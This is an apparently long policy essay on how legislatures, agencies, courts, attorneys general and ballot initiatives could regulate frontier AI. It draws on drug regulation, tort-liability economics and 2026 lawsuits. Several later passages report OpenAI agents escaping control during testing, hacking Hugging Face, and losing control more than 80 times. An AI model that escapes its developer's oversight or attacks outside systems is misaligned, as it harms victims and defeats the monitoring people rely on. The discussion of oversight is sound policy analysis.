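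In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, and to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe. If the agency was too overworked or timid to act, a drug now stayed off the market, when previously it could have gone on sale. The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had cleared since 1938, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

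Drug companies run their own trials, so the FDA depends on their data much as the FAA depended on Boeing's. But the FDA's own reviewers examine that data and decide whether it is good enough. Neither agency's head is protected from removal, so such protection can't explain the difference between the two agencies. Who judges the evidence, and what happens if nobody does, seem to matter more.

The stricter law had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half since 1962, though others dispute how much of the fall the law caused. The FDA is also not fully independent of industry. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that fund much of its drug review in return for review deadlines, and they negotiate the terms every five years. The official who oversaw the approval of the opioid OxyContin in 1995 later went to work for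 its manufacturer.

An AI regulator could copy the rule that a product stays off the market until the agency approves it, but it would have more trouble getting comparable evidence on which to base its decisions. Drug regulators can use randomised trials to find out whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but there is no equally settled method for showing that a model won't help somebody build a weapon.

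### The American and British testing bodies

The US and Britain each have a government institute with some of the expertise an AI regulator would need, but neither institute has a regulator's powers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, also founded in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both test models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before release, largely by agreement with the developers.

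Neither has statutory power to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a developer. Of the six features of independence, they mainly have staff expertise. Ministers can change their priorities or close them without a new law. The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but had not done so as of September 2026.

Developers can refuse testing that is voluntary. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not given the British institute access to their models before release, months after companies and governments had agreed on such testing at an international summit. A testing body that depends on developers' cooperation also has a reason to soften its criticism, since a developer that dislikes one report can withhold its next model.

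Developers may, however, tell more to a body that can't punish them. American pilots have reported safety problems confidentially to NASA since 1976 because they were reluctant to report them to the FAA, which can take away their licences. A government could similarly separate its AI testers from its enforcers, with a law that guarantees the testers access and requires them to report the most serious dangers to the enforcers.

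### Acting without a new statute

A president can act much faster than Congress by using powers in existing laws. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, how they protected their model weights and the results of their safety tests.

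This was arguably a binding rule while it lasted, because companies couldn't opt out of reporting and the Act allows a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilfully withholding information. But President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it.

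California, New York and Illinois all adopted the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in later laws, which shows that even a short-lived order can give legislators a starting point that someone has already tried.

The government can also use existing powers to stop a model, as it did with the export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. It didn't need a new law to impose or lift the controls, so a developer had good reason to lobby the White House directly.

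The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September 2026, is weaker still. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that companies agreed to set up:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
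2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

On paper, the accord goes further than California's SB 53, which requires neither an outside audit nor a board committee. But it has no penalties, and nobody enforces it. It also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or choose a method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet to develop the standards themselves. Trump called the accord morally binding. A company can agree to more in a document like this than it would accept in a statute, because it risks less by breaking the promise.

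Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord allows for its measures to become law eventually. The accord could make this more likely, because a company that already hires an outside auditor has less to lose from a law requiring one. It could also make a law seem less urgent, especially as Trump thinks AI companies should police themselves.

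Orders and accords are most useful when a danger may arrive before a statute can take effect. Suppose an order takes three months to start and lasts two years, while a statute takes two years to pass and take effect. The order covers 21 months in which the public would otherwise have no protection, but when it expires, the public is unprotected again unless legislators have put the statute in place.

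### Whether a captured legislature would create a strong agency

A legislature under industry influence might create a weak agency or underfund a strong one. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that an agency's opponents often help design it and push for rules that make it fail.

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972. In 1981 it told the commission to rely on industry's voluntary standards where these would work, and the commission's staff fell from 978 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007. Throughout this period the president could remove commissioners only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that didn't protect the commission's budget. In 2008, after a scandal over lead paint in imported toys, Congress passed a law with only one House member voting against it. The law strengthened the commission and raised its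 maximum penalty for a related series of violations from $1.825 million to $15 million.

Congress also changed its mind about the FAA. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had lobbied for a law, signed just over three weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, that made it harder for the FAA to limit what it delegated. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency more control over who could represent it. The objection therefore describes how legislatures behave much of the time, but they can act differently after a disaster.

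A weak agency can be a useful start. Under a 1906 law, the FDA's predecessor could act against mislabelled drugs, but only after they were on sale. In 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, Congress required safety checks before sale. When thalidomide arrived, the agency was already in place, with Kelsey on its staff. Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. But each improvement followed a disaster or a near miss, and a disaster caused by AI could be much larger. A weak agency can also do harm if its approval reassures people about a product it hasn't properly checked, as the FAA's approval did.

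Underfunding an agency is easier to prevent. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise $20 million a year from a single developer with $20 billion in revenue, twice the maximum that Congress set aside for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Legislators would do best to set such a fee by permanent law soon after an incident, while voters are paying attention. Developers could still lobby for its repeal, but a majority would have to vote to cut the safety budget, whereas an agency that depends on yearly funding can lose it without such a vote.

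## Courts, liability and state attorneys general

A new agency needs a statute before it can act, but courts can apply laws much older than the AI industry without a new vote in a legislature. People can sue a company that has hurt them, or ask a judge to make the government carry out a duty it already has. A state attorney general can sue on behalf of the public.

### Suing for damages

Tort law lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongly harmed them. Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Under product liability, a company can owe damages even if it was careful, but the person suing still has to show that the product's design or warnings were defective and caused the injury.

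Parents of teenagers who killed themselves brought the best-known AI cases. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued Google and the company's founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four similar cases.

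*Garcia v. Character Technologies* settled before any court ruled on whether the company was liable. Lawyers disagree about what the judge had decided by then. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the question was left undecided. The judge seems to have treated the chatbot as a product only for claims about the app's design, and only to decide whether the case could continue.

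*Raine v. OpenAI* is still undecided, and the litigation could take years. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint made seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence (Raine and Raine, 2025, *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*). OpenAI denied responsibility and said that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). In early 2026 the court grouped the case with 11 others. By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

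OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and if the courts agree, the product liability claims fail. If they treat it as a product, the precedent could also help people harmed by a cyberattack or weapon created using an AI model.

Safety statutes can also help people who sue. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the complaints accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against aiding suicide. In California, breaking a law meant to prevent a particular harm can create a presumption of negligence. A developer that violated a safety statute might face private claims even if no official fined it. That argument is untested for SB 53.

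### When the harm is larger than the company

A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In the standard economic model, it chooses the precautions that make this total as small as possible:

cost of care + probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

The last part is there because a company can't pay out more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

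Suppose a firm with $20 billion in assets is developing a model that has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $300 million precaution would cut the chance to 1%.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $300 million |
| Expected harm to society | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| **Total cost to society** | **$2 billion** | **$1.3 billion** |
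| Damages the firm expects to pay | $400 million | $200 million |
| **Total cost to the firm** | **$400 million** | **$500 million** |

The precaution saves society an expected $1 billion for $300 million, but it saves the firm only $200 million, so the firm declines.

The firm would need $30 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. The largest developers are worth far more than that, but much of their value is what investors expect them to earn, and that value might disappear if the company caused a disaster.

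The calculation also assumes that the victims would win. If they had only a 50% chance of proving their case, a firm with $50 billion would expect to save $250 million by taking the precaution, so it would also decline to take it.

### Weil's proposals

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed closing this gap with strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

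Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if it had taken reasonable care. The law already applies this standard to some activities it considers "abnormally dangerous", and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Strict liability would help victims who can't identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which may be common with a technology that few outsiders understand. But it wouldn't change the outcome in the example, because the firm would still have only $20 billion.

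Insurance would raise that limit. With more than $10 billion of cover, the firm in the example could pay enough in damages to make the precaution worthwhile. The insurer would also have to charge less to firms that took the precaution, since otherwise the firm would let the insurer bear the loss. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. However, insurers may refuse to cover the worst disasters at any price.

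Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests using punitive damages to deter harms too large to insure. Courts would add them when a developer causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, which saves society an expected $1 billion. If the firm can pay only $20 billion, the precaution saves it only $200 million in expected liability. Suppose smaller accidents are five times as likely as the disaster, and the precaution cuts their chance from 10% to 5%. If courts charge the firm a fifth of the unpayable $80 billion, or $16 billion, for each smaller accident, the precaution saves it another $800 million in expected punitive damages. The firm then saves $1 billion in total, the same as society, and takes the precaution.

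This works only if preventing small accidents also prevents large ones. A firm might spend $100 million on preventing small accidents without changing the chance of a disaster, and save up to $1.6 billion in punitive damages. The public would be no safer and would lose the warnings that small accidents provide. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and proposes higher damages for accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. But a judge would then have to estimate how closely the two risks are connected, perhaps with little evidence.

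US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation are rarely acceptable. If the smaller accident in the example did $100 million of damage, Weil's award would be 160 times that amount.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. His approach also means the government doesn't have to work out which precautions are best, because developers would have their own reason to find them.

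Part of his programme still depends on legislators. Judges created strict liability for dangerous activities and could extend it to AI, but compulsory insurance would almost certainly require a statute.

### Ordering a government to act

A court can sometimes make a government regulate a company without judging the company itself. In 1999 a group of organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA "shall" set standards for car pollutants that it judges may endanger public health or welfare. The agency refused in 2003, and Massachusetts and other states sued.

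The Supreme Court ruled for the states by 5 to 4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It reached that result in three steps:

1. Massachusetts could sue because it was losing coastal land to rising seas.
2. Greenhouse gases fitted the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant.
3. The EPA had refused for reasons of general policy, when the Act told it to consider whether the gases were dangerous.

The Court required the EPA only to justify its decision on grounds the Act allowed, not to limit emissions. The agency found in 2009 that greenhouse gases were dangerous and set its first greenhouse gas standards for cars the next year, more than a decade after the original request. In February 2026, under President Trump, it repealed the finding. Even when a court order makes an agency decide a question, a later administration may change the decision.

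Dutch courts went further in a case brought by the environmental foundation Urgenda and about 900 citizens. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut national emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Existing policies would have achieved 17% at most. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It left the choice of measures to the government.

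The judges took the 25% figure from the range of cuts that climate scientists thought developed countries needed to make, a range the Dutch government had accepted in international negotiations. AI has no comparable figure. A claimant could argue that a European government must protect its citizens' lives from dangerous models, but would have trouble telling the court how much protection was enough.

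An American claimant would have a harder time, because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the US Constitution generally doesn't require the government to protect people from private parties. The claimant would need a statute that orders an agency to take a specific action, as the Clean Air Act does. New York's RAISE Act only lets a state office write further rules, so a court probably couldn't order the office to write any. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the responsible official never set its minimum standards for safety frameworks, someone could ask a judge to order the official to set them.

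The claimant would also need to show an injury. Hugging Face could do so after the July 2026 attack, but someone who feared a catastrophe that might never happen probably couldn't.

### How the states made tobacco companies settle

Smokers sued American tobacco companies for 40 years and almost always lost, largely because juries blamed them for choosing to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, avoided that problem by suing on behalf of the state, to recover what it had paid to treat poor people with smoking-related diseases. Other states filed similar suits, and internal documents showed how much the companies had known about the dangers of smoking.

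State attorneys general got binding rules from the tobacco industry in 1998, months after the industry defeated a bill in the Senate. In 1997 the attorneys general and the companies had agreed on a $368.5 billion national deal, but it needed an act of Congress. A senator's bill made the terms tougher, the companies spent about $40 million on advertising against it, and it died in the Senate in June 1998. Five months later 46 states signed a settlement that didn't need Congress. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, and close their main lobbying group.

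The settlement also gave the states a stake in the industry's survival, because the payments they receive depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a judgment, and the company warned that it might go bankrupt. More than 30 states asked the court to lower the bond. An AI settlement that paid states a share of developers' revenue could have the same effect.

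The tobacco litigation is an encouraging precedent for AI, but not a close one. The states could add up hospital bills for smoking-related illness, which had killed people for decades. No state has comparable costs from damage by frontier models, and frontier safety rules are meant to prevent such damage before it happens.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have already put safety conditions on a frontier developer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to become an ordinary business. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed both offices not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of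 humanity".

After reviewing the plan for over a year, California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 with the nonprofit still in control. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms of OpenAI's agreement with Attorney General Rob Bonta. Delaware obtained largely the same commitments.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Who decides or acts |
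|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors must consider "only the Mission", leaving out shareholders' profits | The directors, whom the nonprofit appoints |
| Stopping a release | The nonprofit's safety committee can require measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" | The committee |
| Separation | The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's | The nonprofit |
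| Notice | California gets 21 days' warning of a change in the company's control or mission, or a headquarters move out of the state | The California attorney general, who can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense |
| Access | Senior company staff are available to meet California's officials every quarter | The California attorney general |

Only OpenAI and the California attorney general are parties to the memorandum. They agreed to take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone. Jennings can protect the nonprofit's purpose through Delaware's courts. The memorandum gives third parties, including Hugging Face, no right to enforce it.

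The power to halt a release stands out most among the terms because legislators in California and New York had tried and failed to ban dangerous releases. The committee holds this power, and the attorneys general can insist that it keeps it, but the committee may decide never to use it. The California Department of Justice also agreed that the nonprofit's board could one day give up the special shares through which it controls the company. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the critic Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

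The Hugging Face attack happened nine months after the deal. The models escaped during internal testing, so a power to stop releases wouldn't have helped, though the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) shows that more than 50 organisations had asked Bonta that May to revisit the deal. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware served OpenAI with its own subpoena after the attack.

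These conditions would be hard to extend to other developers. The states had leverage over OpenAI because it was a charity that wanted permission to restructure, whereas a developer that started as a business has no charitable purpose for them to protect.

### The state lawsuits of 2026

Consumer-protection and nuisance laws apply to any company. By June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Florida sued that month and asked for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office also seeks to make OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pay personally. Personal liability could influence a decision-maker who would lose little if the company paid a fine.

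Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts, mostly over harm to children and misleading claims about safety. According to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, they also want judges to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that the models are aligned with human values. No American legislature has enacted such a rule. The states will struggle to get this order because courts usually fit an order to the wrong the plaintiff has proved, and misleading parents about a chatbot has little to do with self-improving models.

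California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, filed in November, bears more directly on frontier safety. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, and missed signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. It also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major lab has found.

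State investigators seem to have learned about the 80 incidents by asking. This is an advantage over SB 53, which defines an incident so narrowly that most of the 80 probably went unreported. But a company may not answer a subpoena fully. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents.

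California wants a judge to require OpenAI to use monitoring and secure testing environments and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The penalty would total $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled Californians. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than a penalty of either size.

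That order depends largely on the claim of "public nuisance", an old legal term for conduct that interferes with the public's health, safety or comfort. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a promise or injured a particular person. Courts disagree about how broadly the claim applies. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it thought the state had extended nuisance law too far.

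### Timing, expertise and proof

Courts award damages only after somebody has been hurt, and a catastrophe could leave nobody able to pay or to sue. Judges can also issue orders to prevent harm. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked after his ex-girlfriend told the court he would use it to plan threats against her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). In that case the woman could name the person and the danger, but a judge would be much less willing to stop a model because experts thought it had a small chance of helping an unknown terrorist.

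The Hugging Face suit falls between these cases, because a limited attack has given the court a reason to act before a worse one happens. Relying on a limited attack to come first is risky, since the first serious accident might not be small.

Most judges also know little about AI, though they can hear experts from both sides, and the burden of proof sometimes helps them. In some California design cases, once the injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A judge who can't tell whether a model was safe enough could then rule against the company for failing to prove it. But judges in different states may reach different conclusions about the same model, and an order against OpenAI doesn't bind its competitors. OpenAI told Fox 7 Austin that it wants policies covering the whole industry (*Texas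 sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). That position suits OpenAI, but it is also a fair criticism of making rules through lawsuits.

Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. OpenAI blames Adam Raine's death partly on how he used its product, and a developer whose model helped a criminal would blame the criminal. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. The Hugging Face attack is unusually easy to trace because OpenAI has said that its agents carried it out. Courts can order a developer to hand over its records, but a victim has to know which developer to sue before asking for them.

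### Whether judges and attorneys general are harder to influence

Someone who thinks legislators serve the industry but expects judges to serve the public runs into the determinacy paradox unless judges have different incentives, which in some ways they do. A court has to deal with a case once it is filed, while a legislature can ignore a bill forever. A company generally can't talk to a judge about a case without the other side present, though its lobbyists can meet a senator privately. Jurors serve for one trial and have no campaigns to fund.

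Money still helps in court. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that organisations that often go to court can settle cases they expect to lose and fight those likely to set a helpful precedent. An AI company could do the same. Character Technologies' settlement left no final ruling for other families to use, whatever the company's reasons for settling.

Many state judges also face elections. After a jury ordered the coal company Massey to pay $50 million, its chief executive spent $3 million to help elect a justice to West Virginia's highest court, and the new justice cast a deciding vote to overturn the verdict. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Caperton v. Massey* (2009) that the justice should have recused himself. AI super PACs could spend on judicial elections too, but they would have to guess which judges would hear AI companies' cases.

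Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California and Delaware, and many attorneys general later run for governor. Suing an unpopular company brings publicity, so an ambitious attorney general may have a selfish reason to protect the public. The same ambition could also make them avoid confronting a major employer or donor.

The OpenAI agreement shows traces of the second motive. The California Department of Justice's memorandum credits the company with "thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars of positive economic impact", and its first condition keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. Bonta listed that commitment next to safety when he announced the deal in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Delaware gets more than a fifth of its general revenue from companies that register there,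 and the Delaware Governor's Office's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) stressed that OpenAI had always called the state its corporate home.

None of this proves that either state accepted weaker safety terms to keep OpenAI, and Bonta sued the company a year later even though AI investment was helping the state budget. But by then the Hugging Face attack had made inaction more embarrassing.

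Having many attorneys general may protect the public more than their motives do. A company can stop a bill by winning over one governor, but winning over one attorney general leaves the others free to sue. None of the eight states that sued in October is home to a leading frontier developer, so they had less to lose by suing than California would. Their attorneys general came from both parties, which makes it harder for the industry to protect itself by supporting one party.

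Legislators can still take these cases away from the courts. American cities began suing gun manufacturers in 1998, and in 2005 Congress gave the manufacturers broad immunity. An early version of California's SB 813 would have shielded some AI developers from injury claims, and the governor vetoed SB 1047, which contained liability clauses. But AI companies that want immunity have to get a bill through both chambers and past a governor or president, and opponents can block it at any of these stages.

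## Ballot measures and citizens' assemblies

In about half of the American states, voters can make law without the legislature. A citizen writes a proposal, called an initiative, and collects signatures from registered voters. If enough people sign, it goes on the ballot, and a majority vote usually makes it law. Governors cannot veto initiatives, so an initiative would avoid the stage that did the most damage to the AI bills in California and New York.

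An initiative can also change the law before anyone votes on it, because its sponsors can offer to withdraw it in return for a statute. Suppose an initiative would cost an industry $1 billion, and a $100 million campaign against it would lower its chance of passing from 80% to 50%. The industry would run the campaign and expect to lose $600 million in total, so it should accept any statute that would cost it less than that. If it also expects to lobby away a quarter of the statute's cost later, it could accept one that would cost up to $800 million as written. Lobbying is less likely to weaken an initiative. According to Ballotpedia, California's legislature can't change one without voters' approval unless the initiative itself allows it.

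### California's privacy bargain of 2018

California made these deals easier in 2014 by letting sponsors withdraw an initiative after it had qualified for the ballot, up to 131 days before the election. Ballotpedia's *List of California ballot initiatives that were withdrawn after signature verification* lists 14 withdrawals by December 2024, some in return for compromise bills. Sponsors may not take anything of value for withdrawing.

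The best-known deal produced the state's privacy law. In October 2017 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, filed an initiative with two allies. It would have let people find out what information businesses held about them and stop its sale. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018), it would also have let consumers and whistleblowers enforce the law, and let people sue over a data breach without proving harm. The sponsors needed 365,880 signatures and collected about 625,000. IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018) reports that, by some accounts, technology and telecoms companies were ready to spend $100 million to defeat the measure.

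The sponsors of California's privacy ballot initiative had until 28 June 2018 to withdraw it. A week before the deadline, they agreed to do so if the governor signed an acceptable bill in time. Legislators rewrote AB 375, a bill that had already died, as the alternative (JD Supra's *California Legislative Effort to Avert Privacy Ballot Initiative* (2018)). Both houses passed it with no votes against, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on the day of the deadline.

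The initiative almost certainly caused the legislature to pass the bill. The same legislature had let an earlier privacy bill die, and little except the deadline can explain why it then passed one within days. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog credited the initiative with providing "the leverage to reach a compromise", though it thought the bill might be weaker than the initiative. For example, the statute let people sue over data breaches but left most other enforcement to the attorney general.

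The sponsors had also given up protection against later changes, a trade-off that IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature* (2018) says they knowingly accepted. Legislators passed the first amendments two months after the deal. In 2019 they passed five more amending bills, which included exemptions for employees' data. *California Privacy Legislation* (Ringrose and Greenberg, 2020) lists three others that failed, including proposals to exempt some data sharing with government agencies and to redefine anonymised data.

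Mactaggart responded with a second initiative and this time took it to a vote. It passed as Proposition 24 in November 2020, with 56% in favour. It set up a state privacy agency and let the legislature amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further the law's purpose. An AI safety initiative could copy this amendment clause. Legislators could then update a computing threshold or add a test, but a court could strike down an amendment that removed audits.

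### Rival measures on children and chatbots

OpenAI sponsored one of the main AI initiatives planned for 2026. In October 2025 California Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots written by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Later that month the group filed an initiative that would have barred minors from using some chatbots and set damages for harm, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. OpenAI filed its own in December. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) reports that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law. Under the terms of both measures, if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect.

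A company can use a weaker rival measure to defeat a strict one without persuading anyone to vote no. Suppose 58% of voters support the strict measure, and a large advertising budget raises support for the weak one to 62%. Both pass, but only the weak one becomes law because it received more votes.

In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals. The joint measure required independent audits for risks to children and banned advertising aimed at them. But it dropped Common Sense's ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexual conversation and replaced families' right to sue with enforcement by the attorney general (Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026)). Two groups outside the deal said the measure would shield technology companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety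 advocates*.

The joint measure never reached the voters. Its backers shelved it while the legislature worked on a bill, but a critic, Adam Billen of the campaign group Encode, said OpenAI had not withdrawn it. In an article reposted by MEXC, he said only OpenAI could withdraw it or pay for the signatures, and called this a common tactic in California.

Newsom signed the bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that it passed by 39 to 0 and 64 to 4. The law requires crisis support, default time limits for children and independent audits. It also lets families sue over several kinds of violation. The legislature thus restored a right that had been dropped from the merged initiative, whereas in 2018 the statute was weaker than the initiative.

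It is harder to credit the initiatives for this law than for the privacy law, because neither initiative had qualified for the ballot and no deadline forced the legislature to act. Raine's death had also made chatbots a pressing issue. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also moved from opposing state AI laws to negotiating them. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic joined the talks, and Anthropic obtained an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18.

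California now requires outside audits of chatbots' effects on children but not of the catastrophic risks from frontier models. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* calls the child safety audits the first in the country. The difference fits Culpepper's argument that business has less influence over issues voters follow closely, since a parent can picture a chatbot harming a child much more easily than a model escaping its developer's control.

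### An initiative on AI safety

Alexander Oldham, who had no experience of political campaigns, came closest to putting AI safety itself to California's voters. In December 2025 he filed two initiatives to create state watchdogs that would hold AI companies to their commitments, including commitments to release advanced models securely. After the state cleared the initiatives for signature gathering, OpenAI looked into his background, found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, and asked the state's campaign-finance regulator to investigate.

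Oldham withdrew both measures in February 2026, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). He said he had barely known his stepsister for 20 years, and Anthropic said it had no part in the measures and opposed them. The measures would probably have failed anyway, because Oldham needed hundreds of thousands of signatures, which typically cost millions of dollars to collect, and he had only wanted to raise awareness. Even an initiative meant to free lawmaking from wealthy interests needs a sponsor who can pay for signatures and withstand a large company's scrutiny.

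### The data-centre votes of November 2026

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026, and reports that voters chose tighter limits in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which voted against extra review of large industrial projects. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a count of 44 restrictions.

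Many of the measures cap a data centre's electricity demand, often at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for a few months. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard went further and banned data centres outright, with about three-quarters of the vote (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). A Kansas measure bans the most water-intensive data centres for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it (The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026)).

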